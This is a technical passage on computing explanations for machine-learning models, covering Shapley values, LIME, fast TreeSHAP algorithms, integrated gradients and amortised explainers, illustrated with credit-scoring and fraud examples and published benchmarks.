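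Explanations of the log-odds and of the probability disagree partly because the conversion between the two is nonlinear. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, two background cases have log-odds of 0 and 4. The average log-odds is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the average of the two probabilities, 50% and 98%, is 74%. The two explanations therefore start from different baselines. The same change in log-odds also changes the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting log-odds.

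Explaining the decision itself, rather than the score, makes a bigger difference. In the worked example, if a pass counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0 and the baseline is the average applicant, utilisation gets −2/3, while missed payments and years of history get −1/6 each. History accounted for less than a tenth of the score gap but ties with missed payments here, because the calculation counts only whether a feature takes a hybrid below 620, not by how much. Kumar and Chandran also find that these attributions jump at the cut-off, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. Explaining the score and stating the threshold separately avoids this.

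Calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed rates, needs the same care. If it only multiplies the log-odds by a positive constant and adds a second constant, it scales every attribution equally and keeps their order, provided the comparison cases stay the same. A nonlinear adjustment can change the order. Even a linear one can change which past applicants score just above the pass mark, and so which cases the lender uses for comparison.

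### Grouping features

One of the data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' study asked how to assign importance to features that affect each other. One answer is to treat them as a single feature. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, credit limit and utilisation because any two determine the third. They always replace all three together. Teams can do the same with a category, such as type of employment, that the model receives as several yes-or-no columns.

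A team should decide how to group features before calculating attributions, because adding up separate attributions afterwards can give a different answer. Suppose a model adds 60 points of risk only when a balance is high, a limit is low and a payment is missing, and none of these is true of the baseline. If each condition is treated separately, each gets 20 points, so balance and limit together get 40. If balance and limit are grouped from the start, the 60 points are split between two players instead of three, so the group gets 30.

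Grouping also makes the explanation less specific. An attribution for "card borrowing" doesn't show the applicant whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit, so a lender that wants to name one of them needs further analysis.

### LIME

LIME generates many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features, and uses the weights in that sum as the attributions. Unlike Shapley values, these attributions don't have to add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

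LIME's results vary because its copies are random. In the worked example, an extra ten percentage points of utilisation lowers the score by 10 + 5M points, where M is the number of missed payments, so someone with two missed payments loses 20. A straight-line fit gives one figure for the whole neighbourhood, which will be about 19 if the copies average 1.8 missed payments and about 21 if they average 2.2. Using more copies reduces this variation, and fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable. The team still has to decide how far the neighbourhood extends. If it includes so many ordinary applicants that the average falls to one missed payment, the figure drops to about 15, however many copies LIME uses.

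*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested LIME with 1,000 copies per case on artificial data where the important features were known. When outcomes depended on simple weighted sums, about 92% of the features LIME ranked highest were truly important, compared with 80% for SHAP. On two tasks with curved or combined effects, LIME's figure fell to 42% and 37%, and SHAP's to 52% and 48%. Katakam was promoting a rival method, but LIME's decline is to be expected because it fits straight lines to curved relationships.

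### What to store with each explanation

Besides the feature values, model version and threshold, a firm should store the settings that produced the explanation. For the refused applicant, the record might look like this:

| Setting | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did this applicant fail when others narrowly passed? |
| Output explained | Credit score in points, before the threshold |
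| Baseline | Applicant just above the pass mark: U = 7, M = 0, Y = 4 |
| Baseline output | 638 |
| Missing features | Replaced with baseline values |
| Groups | None |
| Method | Exact Shapley values, with software version |
| Random seed and number of samples | Not applicable |
| Attributions | U −15, M −115, Y −2 |

If the method uses background data, the firm should save a fixed, numbered copy of the cases and store that number with each explanation. A description such as "500 recent applicants" isn't enough, because a later query could return different people. The copy contains real people's financial records, so it needs the same protection and deletion rules as the firm's other customer data. If those rules require deletion before the period for disputes ends, the firm could use invented but realistic applicants instead.

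## Computing explanations for tree models at volume

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each extra feature. The three-feature credit model in the previous section has eight groups. The bank's fraud model has 87 features and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ groups, too many for any computer to try for even one payment. For neural networks and many other models, no known exact method avoids this growth.

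Tree ensembles are an exception because whether a case reaches a particular leaf depends only on the questions that lead there, at most six in the bank's model. Software can therefore calculate attributions one leaf at a time and add them up across leaves and trees. For many classifiers, the total explains the log-odds. Scott Lundberg and colleagues published the first fast algorithm for this, TreeSHAP, in 2020. Its running time grows polynomially with the tree's depth instead of doubling with each feature.

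### TreeSHAP on one tree

The most common version of TreeSHAP is path-dependent and needs no background data. Suppose a small tree predicts the probability that a borrower defaults. It first splits on whether income is low, which is true of 40% of the training rows. Half of those rows also have high debt. The tree predicts 0.8 for low income with high debt, 0.4 for low income without it, and 0.1 for everyone else.

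Now take an applicant with low income and high debt. If a feature is present, the software follows the applicant's branch. If it is missing, the software follows both branches and weights them by their share of training rows:

| Features present | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) + 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.38 |
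| Both | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Income adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.42 if it comes after debt, so its attribution is the average, 0.36. Debt adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes after income, so its attribution is 0.14. The two attributions add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.80.

TreeSHAP reaches the same numbers without listing the groups. On its way down the tree, it keeps one running total for each group size, covering all the groups of that size at once. These totals are enough because a group's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. A path of depth D has up to D features and about D totals, so sharing out the credit takes roughly D² steps per leaf. The full cost, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives for a single row, is proportional to:

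rows explained × trees × leaves per tree × depth²

For the bank's 250 trees, with up to 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that comes to 576,000 steps per payment. Scoring the payment takes at most 1,500 questions. A step and a question don't take the same amount of computation, but explaining a payment clearly takes far more than scoring it.

### Removing the cost of depth

Later algorithms mostly reduce the depth² term. In this table, L is the number of leaves per tree, D is the depth, and d is the largest number of different features on any path. d can be smaller than D because a path may split on the same feature more than once.

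| Path-dependent algorithm | Steps per row and tree | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP (2020) | L × D² | Rounding errors on very deep trees |
| FastTreeSHAP v1 (2021) | L × D², with less work per step | Same as TreeSHAP |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 (2021) | L × D | Preparation grows with 2ᴰ |
| GPUTreeSHAP (2022) | L × D², many at once | Maximum depth of 32 |
| Linear TreeSHAP (2022) | L × D | Severe rounding errors |
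| TreeGrad-Shap and QuadraSHAP (2026) | L × d/2 | Fewer ready-made integrations |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP (2026) | L × 8 | Not strictly exact above 16 features per path |

Jilei Yang at LinkedIn developed FastTreeSHAP. Its second version does part of the calculation once per tree and reuses it for every row, which removes one factor of tree depth from the running time. This preparation roughly doubles with each extra level, so the second version suits shallow trees. GPUTreeSHAP takes the same number of steps but spreads them over a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that applies the same operation to many numbers at once. It splits the trees into separate paths and packs paths of similar length together so that less of the chip sits idle.

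Linear TreeSHAP stores the totals for different group sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial, so it can add whole subtrees together before applying the Shapley weights instead of treating every leaf separately. But it recovers the coefficients by solving a set of equations that greatly magnifies small rounding errors. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) measured errors for Linear TreeSHAP up to 10¹⁵ times larger than those of their own TreeGrad-Shap.

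TreeGrad-Shap was the first of three tree methods to avoid those equations with quadrature, a way of calculating an average over a continuous range from a few well-chosen points. The idea starts from the fact that a Shapley value is an average over random orderings of the features. One way to produce a random ordering is to give each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. If income arrives at time p, debt has already arrived with probability p. Income adds 0.42 in that case and 0.30 otherwise, so on average it adds:

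0.30 × (1 − p) + 0.42 × p = 0.30 + 0.12p

Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 0.36, as before.

With more features, listing the groups would again take too long. But the arrival times are independent, so each leaf's average is a simple product. For feature *i*, a leaf contributes:

$$c\,w\,(q_i-1)\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-p+p\,q_j\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the leaf's prediction and $w$ is its share of the training rows. The product covers the other features on the path. If the applicant's value for feature $j$ leads towards the leaf, $q_j$ is 1 divided by the share of rows that went the same way at that feature's splits; otherwise $q_j$ is 0. The leaf for low income and high debt has $c$ = 0.8, $w$ = 0.2, $q$ = 2.5 for income and $q$ = 2 for debt, so it contributes 0.24 + 0.24p to income. The other two leaves contribute 0.12 − 0.12p and −0.06, and the three add up to 0.30 + 0.12p.

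The result is always a polynomial in p whose degree is at most one less than the number of different features on the path. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, averages such a polynomial exactly using about half as many points as there are features. The example needs one point, p = 0.5, where 0.30 + 0.12p is 0.36. Six features need three points. The software calculates the products at all the points as it goes down the tree and adds up the subtrees on the way back, so it never has to recover the polynomial's coefficients.

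*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) always uses eight quadrature points. This gives exact results for paths with up to 16 different features, and in the paper's tests the error on longer paths was too small to appear in the software's 32-bit output. Shallow trees need fewer points, but doing the same arithmetic on every path suits modern processors, which can handle several points at once.

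Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *QuadraSHAP* to other models whose outputs are sums of products, including some survival models. A user can set the largest acceptable error, and the software calculates in advance how many quadrature points will keep the error within that limit. They note that, for trees on an ordinary processor, all three quadrature methods perform the same calculation and differ only in the number of points and the code.

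### Rounding errors in deep trees

Even the original TreeSHAP fails on deep enough trees. Its intermediate numbers grow very large and then nearly cancel, leaving mostly rounding error. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu found that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. Mohammadi and colleagues tested random forests that classified text, with trees up to 100 levels deep. At that depth, the sum of the attributions was off by about 10⁹ for TreeSHAP and FastTreeSHAP, and by at least 10¹⁸⁶ for Linear TreeSHAP. QuadraSHAP's error was no more than 10⁻¹³. On a forest with a maximum depth of 20, the stable methods all agreed.

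Linear TreeSHAP can also fail on less extreme models. In a test with artificial data and only 10 features, its total was off by about 10 once the forest had 10,000 leaves. A live system could store these wrong totals without raising an error, so it should run the completeness test, which catches this fault.

### Speed, and what has shipped

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu timed Quadrature-TreeSHAP on 12 models built with XGBoost, a widely used open-source library for tree ensembles. The models were trained on four public datasets, and each test explained 1,000 rows. On an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as XGBoost's existing TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. On an Nvidia V100 GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP.

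The largest gain on the Intel processor came from a model 52 levels deep. On the four models of depth 6, like the bank's, the method was at most 2.26 times as fast, which is still useful, though shallow models were already quick to explain. The larger models took about two nanoseconds per leaf for each row. At that rate, the bank could explain a whole day's 4.2 million payments in a few minutes on the same machine.

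The gains were greater for Shapley interaction values, which measure how much the effect of one feature depends on another. On the Intel processor, the new method calculated pairwise interaction values 3.80 to 58.11 times as fast. On the GPU, however, it was slower than GPUTreeSHAP for three of the 11 models that had results for both methods.

XGBoost replaced its earlier TreeSHAP code with Quadrature-TreeSHAP in version 3.3.0, according to the release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. Teams call the same function as before. The SHAP package benefits too, because it passes path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models to XGBoost. The notes titled *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* also cover version 3.4.0, which extended the range of tree depths that the GPU code handles. Version 3.3.0 requires Python 3.12 or later, so teams running an older Python in production will still be using the old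 algorithm.

Mohammadi and colleagues then compared their GPU code with XGBoost 3.4.1 on an Nvidia RTX A6000. QuadraSHAP was faster in 17 of 18 tests, by a factor of about 5.5 on average and 62 at most. The largest gain came from a single tree with 16,384 leaves, which is an unusual model to put into production. On forests of 32 trees with 64 rows per request, QuadraSHAP roughly matched XGBoost in one test and was slower in the other. XGBoost prepares the model and sends it to the GPU again for every request, while QuadraSHAP keeps it there. QuadraSHAP's advantage therefore matters most for systems that explain a few cases at a time.

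### Equivalent trees with different explanations

Path-dependent attributions have a problem that no faster algorithm can fix: they depend on the order of a tree's questions. Suppose the small tree above had 100 training rows. Twenty had low income and high debt, 20 had low income only, 10 had high debt only, and 50 had neither. A second tree could ask about debt first and then income, and give every applicant exactly the same prediction. For the applicant with low income and high debt, the attributions would be:

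| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, income first | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Path-dependent, debt first | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Background data, either tree | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The main reason for the prediction changes from income to debt, even though the two trees are the same model for every practical purpose.

The difference comes from how the software fills in missing features. In the first tree, only low-income rows reach the question about debt, so when debt is missing, the software uses a 50% chance of high debt, although only 30% of all rows have it. When income is missing, it uses the overall figure of 40% for low income, although two-thirds of the rows with high debt have low income. Because the question about income comes first, the software accounts for the correlation when debt is missing but not when income is missing.

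The background version fills in missing feature values using all 100 rows. It uses only the model's outputs, so the tree's structure doesn't affect the explanation. Nadel and Wettenstein consider it the most accurate of the common methods for this reason.

The path-dependent version also always uses the training data as its comparison group, so a lender explaining a refusal can't compare the applicant with people who narrowly passed. It can credit a feature that has no effect on the output, though only if some tree splits on that feature. And because small changes in training data can reorder a tree's splits, retraining might change the reasons people receive even if hardly any predictions change. These faults matter less to an engineer looking for a broken feature in one version of a model.

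### Using millions of background rows

Teams have often preferred the path-dependent version because computing explanations with background data was slow. The SHAP package compares every explained row with every background row, so its running time grows with the product of the two numbers. Nadel and Wettenstein also report that the package supports only 100 background rows and ignores the rest without warning. If a team supplies 5,000 rows in date order, the package may be comparing every explained row with only the 100 oldest, and a stored record that lists all 5,000 as the background would be wrong.

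PLTreeSHAP, which Artjom Zern and colleagues published in 2023, processes the trees and background data once, before explaining any rows. Its running time grows with the number of background rows plus the number of explained rows, instead of the product of the two. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, does the same with less computation for each explained row.

Woodelf groups background rows by which conditions on a path they match, since there are few possible patterns. For the leaf with low income and high debt, a background row can match both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither, so the 100 rows above reduce to four counts: 20, 20, 10 and 50. A path with six conditions has 64 possible patterns, whether the background contains 100 rows or 5 million. Woodelf counts the rows with each pattern and calculates the attributions for every pattern that an explained row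 could have. Explaining a row then only requires looking up one entry per feature at each leaf and adding them together.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested Woodelf on public network-intrusion data, using an XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth 6. They explained about 3 million rows with 127 features against a background of about 5 million rows. On a rented machine with 50 GB of memory, Woodelf took 162 seconds on the CPU and 16 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU. PLTreeSHAP, the best earlier method, took 44 minutes. They estimated that GPUTreeSHAP would need three months and the SHAP package eight years.

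Woodelf can also calculate path-dependent values, which use no background rows. This took 96 seconds for the same rows on the CPU, so using millions of background rows took less than twice as long for shallow trees. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to accept explanations that depend on the order of a tree's splits for such models.

Deep trees are harder for Woodelf because its preparation grows with 3ᴰ, where D is the tree's depth. At each question, both the explained row and the background row can go towards the leaf, only the explained row can, or only the background row can. If neither does, no mixture of the two will reach the leaf, so Woodelf can skip that combination. The three remaining possibilities per question give 729 combinations at a depth of 6 and more than 14 million at a depth of 15.

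In *WOODELF-HD*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) reduce this to 2ᴰ, or about 33,000 at a depth of 15. They found that the attributions for the case where both rows go towards the leaf are the sum of those for the other two cases, so the software doesn't have to calculate them separately. They also merge repeated questions about the same feature and process one leaf at a time to save memory.

Their main test used public fraud data, with 118,108 explained rows and 472,432 background rows. The models each had 100 trees from LightGBM, another popular library. The machine had 50 GB of memory, and the GPU was an Nvidia T4:

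| Depth | PLTreeSHAP | Woodelf | Woodelf-HD | Woodelf-HD on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 186 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 3.8 hours | 58 minutes | 104 seconds | 99 seconds |
| 15 | 12.8 hours (estimate) | 36 hours (estimate) | 285 seconds | 171 seconds |
| 18 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 24 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 21 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 3 hours | 12 minutes |

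All of these speed tests come from the people who developed the fastest method. The differences for deeper trees are too large for careful tuning to explain, but a team should check the smaller differences by timing the methods on its own model.

### Choosing an algorithm

The purpose of the explanation should decide between background data and the path-dependent version. Depth, volume and hardware then narrow the choice:

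| Task | Tree depth | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a few cases against up to 100 comparison cases | Up to about 30 | SHAP package with background data |
| Explain many cases, or use a large background | Up to about 15 | Woodelf-HD on an ordinary processor |
| Explain many cases, or use a large background | About 16 to 21 | Woodelf-HD on a GPU |
| Debug or monitor an XGBoost model | Any usual depth | XGBoost 3.3.0 or later, with a GPU for very large models |
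| Debug or monitor another kind of forest | Above about 30 | QuadraSHAP or TreeGrad-Shap |

The SHAP package is adequate for the first task because the comparison group is small. If a lender compares each refused applicant with 50 people who narrowly passed, SHAP takes about 4.8 million steps per applicant for a model the size of the bank's, which is manageable for a few applicants at a time. For a single case, Woodelf's preparation may take longer than SHAP's calculation. But Woodelf's tables don't depend on the case, so a team could in principle build them once per model version and reuse them.

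A GPU is often unnecessary. At a tree depth of 6, Woodelf-HD was slightly slower on the GPU than on the CPU. The GPU saved much time only at depths of 15 and above.

Teams should also check how deep their trees are. XGBoost limits depth to 6 by default, but LightGBM sets no default limit and can grow a single branch very deep. If the background is large and the trees are deeper than 21, a team has to cut the background to a small sample or retrain the model with a depth limit. Retraining doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker cite a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13, and Woodelf-HD can handle that depth on an ordinary processor.

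## Computing explanations for neural networks

Neural networks have no equivalent of the fast tree algorithms. A team can instead use the network's gradients, estimate Shapley values by sampling, or train a second network to predict the attributions.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. Deep learning software already computes gradients for training, and one backward pass through the network gives them for every feature at once. But the gradient at the input itself can be misleading. If a fraud score has levelled off near its maximum, small changes to the features barely move it, so every gradient is close to zero, including those of the features that pushed the score up.

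Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the line. Software approximates the integral with $m$ steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass:

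$$IG_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

A model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, outputs 6 at the point (2, 3). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to the point. It averages 1.5, so x₁'s attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, so x₂'s attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. The two attributions add up to the output.

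With four steps, the formula uses α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.375 instead of 0.5. Each feature then gets 2.25, for a total of 4.5. The shortfall of 1.5 shows that four steps are too few. Using the midpoint of each step instead gives each feature exactly 3 with the same amount of computation.

Attributions can add up to the correct total even when there are too few steps, because their errors can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. The four-step formula gives 0.75 and −0.75, and both pairs add up to zero. A safer test is to double the number of steps and check whether any attribution changes.

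Integrated gradients depends only on the function the network computes, so two networks with identical outputs get identical attributions. Path-dependent tree explanations lack this property. But integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even with the same baseline. For f = x₁ × x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Shapley values split the output equally, while integrated gradients gives x₁ a third and x₂ two-thirds.

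### How Uber built it into a platform

Uber described the engineering in a 2025 post, *Enabling Deep Model Explainability with Integrated Gradients at Uber*. Its teams train, deploy and monitor models on a shared platform called Michelangelo. Uber chose integrated gradients for the method's mathematical properties, support for both TensorFlow and PyTorch, and results in Uber's own ablation tests.

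Uber's Michelangelo platform normally saves models in formats that make them portable and consistent but don't provide gradients. Uber changed its pipelines to also save the raw TensorFlow or PyTorch model, along with its baseline settings and a description of its inputs. Production systems still use the original format. Any team that keeps two copies of a model should check that they return the same scores, because otherwise the explanations may not apply to the model used in production.

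A wrapper around each raw model converts inputs into the form the network expects and selects the output to explain. It can also include the calibration layer that turns a raw output into a probability. This works for common methods such as Platt scaling, which have usable gradients, but would not work for isotonic regression, whose output rises in steps with zero gradient on each step.

Categorical features such as cities were harder to handle because they don't vary continuously and so have no gradient. The network converts each category into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training, and Uber calculates attributions for those numbers instead. The software has to run both the case and its baseline as far as the embedding layer and collect gradients there. Uber extended the existing implementations in both frameworks to support this.

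Further tools combine the results into one figure per category. For example, if a city's three embedding values get +0.20, −0.05 and +0.10, the city gets +0.25. Adding the signed figures keeps the overall total correct, whereas adding their absolute values would not. The method still has a weakness here because points between two cities' embeddings don't represent any city, and the network may behave oddly at those points.

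New data can contain categories that the network never saw in training. These have no embedding, so they can crash the explanation calculation or make its result meaningless. Uber's software either skips these inputs or substitutes a safe default. Both methods keep a batch running, but skipping leaves some of the least familiar cases unexplained, and a default gives the right explanation only if the live model used the same default.

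Teams turn on explanations by editing the configuration files that already control training and evaluation. In those files they choose the layers, the form of the output and the baseline, which can be zero, the mean, the median or custom values. Uber says that choosing layers and baselines still takes deep knowledge of the model and that new users face a steep learning curve. It is working on making layer selection more automatic.

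Each explanation needs many passes through the network, so Uber uses Ray, an open-source system for spreading work across processors. In some cases, this cut run time by more than 80%, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

The system runs offline, either in batches during training and evaluation or in notebooks where staff investigate individual predictions. Uber was still exploring explanations for live requests because they require a lot of computation. A separate talk by Uber engineer Eric Wang, summarised on Alluxio's *ML Explainability in Michelangelo*, also covers offline explanations. Uber lists regulators and users among the people it must answer to, but the published design can explain a prediction to them only some time after it is made.

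### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Some systems provide no useful gradients, which may be because another company hosts the network or because the output passes through a tree ensemble. Sampling methods can be used for these systems because they need only the model's outputs.

Permutation sampling puts the features in a random order, starts from the baseline and switches in the real values one at a time. It credits each feature with the resulting change in output, then averages these changes over many orders. In the earlier credit model, the average applicant scored 655 and the refused applicant 506. Switching in utilisation, then missed payments, then history takes the score to 580, 520 and 506, giving changes of −75, −60 and −14. The reverse order gives −100, −35 and −14 for the same features. The averages are −87.5, −47.5 and −14, which are the exact Shapley values.

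*Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves that one order of the features and its reverse give exact Shapley values if no effect in the model involves more than two features at once. For a model with 87 features, that takes 174 model calls. Neural networks usually contain more complicated interactions, so the software has to average over more pairs of orders.

KernelSHAP treats the attributions as the coefficients of a regression. It runs the model on random groups of features and finds the attributions whose sums come closest to the results, while keeping the overall total correct. The regression gives more weight to very small and very large groups, where one feature's effect is easiest to see. With four features, for example, each group of one or three has twice the weight of each group of two. If the regression included every group, it would return exact Shapley values.

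For both methods, the typical error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many model calls. Mayer and Wüthrich checked this for KernelSHAP on an artificial function with four features, repeating the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes. The spread of the estimates followed this rule closely, falling to about a sixteenth as the sample size grew 256-fold.

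This slow improvement matters when two reasons are close. If the largest attributions are −50 and −47 and each has a standard error of 4, another run could easily swap their order. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, show how to estimate this uncertainty during the calculation and stop when it is small enough. They also pair each group of features with the features left out of it, which reduces the error for the same number of calls. In their test on census data, random variation accounted for nearly all of KernelSHAP's error, so more samples would remove most of it.

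More recent work changes which groups the software samples. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) presents a method that samples every group size equally often. The method's advantage over KernelSHAP was greatest with many features and few samples.

Sampling still takes a lot of computation for large networks. The SHAP package's KernelSHAP samples 2,440 groups of features by default for an input with 196 features. If the baseline is a set of 100 background cases, each group requires 100 runs of the network, so one explanation requires 244,000.

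### Training a network to predict attributions

An amortised explainer is a second model that learns to predict attributions in one pass. Training it is expensive, but the organisation pays that cost once per model version instead of once per request. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, found a way to train one without first calculating any correct attributions. In the credit example, a training step would go like this:

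1. Pick a training case at random, such as the refused applicant.
2. Run the explainer. Early in training, it might predict −80 for utilisation, −50 for missed payments and −10 for history.
3. Correct the total. The predictions add up to −140, but the applicant scores 149 below the baseline, so add −3 to each to get −83, −53 and −13.
4. Pick a random group of features, using KernelSHAP's weights, and run the credit model with only that group present. With utilisation alone, the score is 75 below the baseline.
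5. Square the difference between the measured −75 and the predicted −83, which gives 64.
6. Adjust the explainer slightly to reduce that figure, then repeat with another case and group.

Over many repetitions, this minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the explainer's weights, $y$ is the class (the possible outcome being explained) and $v_{x,y}(S)$ is the model's output for that class with only the features in $S$ present.

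The exact attribution for utilisation, −87.5, would do worse than the explainer's prediction on the group in step 4, with a squared error of about 156. But across all six groups that training can pick, the exact attributions have an average squared error of about 104, against 121 for the explainer's prediction. Training therefore moves the explainer towards the right answer. Even a perfect explainer would not reach zero error, so a team can't tell from the training error how accurate its explainer is. The completeness test doesn't help either, because step 3 makes even useless predictions add up correctly.

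FastSHAP's default setting uses another network to estimate the output when features are missing. That network approximates the conditional method, so a team explaining a decision about one person should use a fixed baseline or background data instead. Jethani and colleagues tested both options on bank marketing data and found that FastSHAP kept its speed advantage.

Another test, using news, census and bankruptcy data, measured accuracy against KernelSHAP run until its estimates stabilized. Ordinary KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls per case to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass, while permutation sampling with paired orders needed only 200 to 500.

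For images, Jethani and colleagues recorded these times on one Nvidia V100 GPU and eight processor cores, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs:

| Method | Training time | Time to explain 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 11.6 hours | 2.4 seconds |
| Integrated gradients | None | 55 seconds |
| KernelSHAP | None | 7.6 hours |

At these speeds, FastSHAP makes up for its training time after about 1,500 images compared with KernelSHAP and about 800,000 compared with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is the simpler choice for a team that has access to gradients and needs only a single baseline, unless it has a very high volume of images to explain.

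### Learning from noisy estimates

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, train the explainer on cheap, inaccurate attributions. They run a sampling method briefly on each training case and teach a network to predict the results. Suppose the estimates for two nearly identical applicants are −80 and −95. The network can't fit both, so it predicts something in between, which is probably closer to the truth than either. In general, if the estimates are right on average:

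average squared error against noisy estimates = average squared error against true values + noise

The explainer can't affect the noise, so reducing the first quantity also reduces the second. But if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the network will learn that bias. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with a biased sampling method called SGD-Shapley, which produced poor explainers.

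The main test used photographs divided into 196 patches and compared the explainers' predictions with KernelSHAP runs of one million samples. The explainers were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, though they were trained on estimates that used about a tenth as many. With the same total computation, the explainer had lower error than KernelSHAP on datasets of 250 to 10,000 images. It performed about as well as FastSHAP, with a simpler training procedure.

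### Accuracy in more recent tests

An explainer with a small average error can still rank the wrong feature first. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained explainers for logistic regression and tree models on fraud, credit, income and health data, then compared their outputs with those of long KernelSHAP runs. The top-ranked feature matched in 90% of cases with a zero baseline, 80% with ordinary background data, 63% with the conditional method and 53% with counterfactuals as baselines.

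Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the explainers' fidelity as high, which is reasonable for their purpose of comparing types of Shapley value. But for a lender that has to state its principal reasons, 80% would mean that one refused applicant in five gets a different main reason than a longer calculation would give. That is too many, especially when the lender has days to write the letter and could run the longer calculation in that time.

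Researchers are extending the approach to models where sampling requires the most computation. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses FastSHAP for models that answer questions about images, because accurate sampling can take thousands of model runs per case. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies a similar method to networks that simulate physical systems. Its explainer was orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP, with low error, and worked at different resolutions without retraining.

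*GRAIL* (2026) describes an explainer for time series that learned only to predict the average attribution until the researchers added position as an input. Its network had treated every position in the series alike, so it couldn't learn that the same pattern matters more at some times than at others. A production system with this fault would return plausible numbers that don't explain individual cases.

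Other methods avoid extra model calls by working from a dataset alone. Rawal and colleagues fit one additive model to a whole dataset of inputs and outputs. It measures how much knowing a feature's value helps someone predict the system's output, rather than how the output changes when that value changes. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca, 2026) uses a pretrained network to estimate Shapley-style attributions for new datasets without access to the model. It was about as accurate as explainers trained on two to ten SHAP examples. But two models can give the same output for every case in a dataset while relying on different features, and no method that uses only the data can distinguish them. Estimates from such methods may help an outside auditor decide what to investigate, but they can't establish why a system refused a particular person.

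*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) trains an additive model that produces Shapley values directly, and suggests a test of whether SHAP suits a dataset. If an additive model can match the black box's accuracy, SHAP explanations are generally trustworthy there. If it can't, the black box probably relies on interactions that SHAP doesn't show. In the multiplication example, x₁ and x₂ each get 3, just as they would in a model that added 3 and 3, so the attributions don't show that either feature is worthless without the other. If the additive model does match the black box's accuracy, a team choosing a model may not need the black box.

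### Maintaining and checking a second model

An amortised explainer is trained for one version of one model. If a team replaces the model but keeps the old explainer, the software will still return attributions, and the correction in step 3 will make them add up to the new model's output, so users will see no sign of the mismatch. The team therefore has to retrain, test and release the two together, and store the explainer's version with each explanation. If the team retrains its model every day and the explainer takes twelve hours to train, the explainer will be out of date half the time.

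Unusual inputs are a bigger problem, since an explainer learns mostly from common cases. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a related result for simplified models used as explanations. Such a model can match the original well on average and still be wrong in a region where inputs are rare, and a modest shift of data towards that region exposes the error.

In a live system, the cases that need explaining may already be in such a region. The illustrative bank flags about 3,900 of its 4.2 million daily payments. At that rate, a random sample of a million payments would include only about 930 flagged payments, so an explainer trained on it could have a low average error and still be inaccurate on the payments that analysts review and customers dispute. The training data should include many more flagged payments, and the team should measure the explainer's accuracy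 on them separately.

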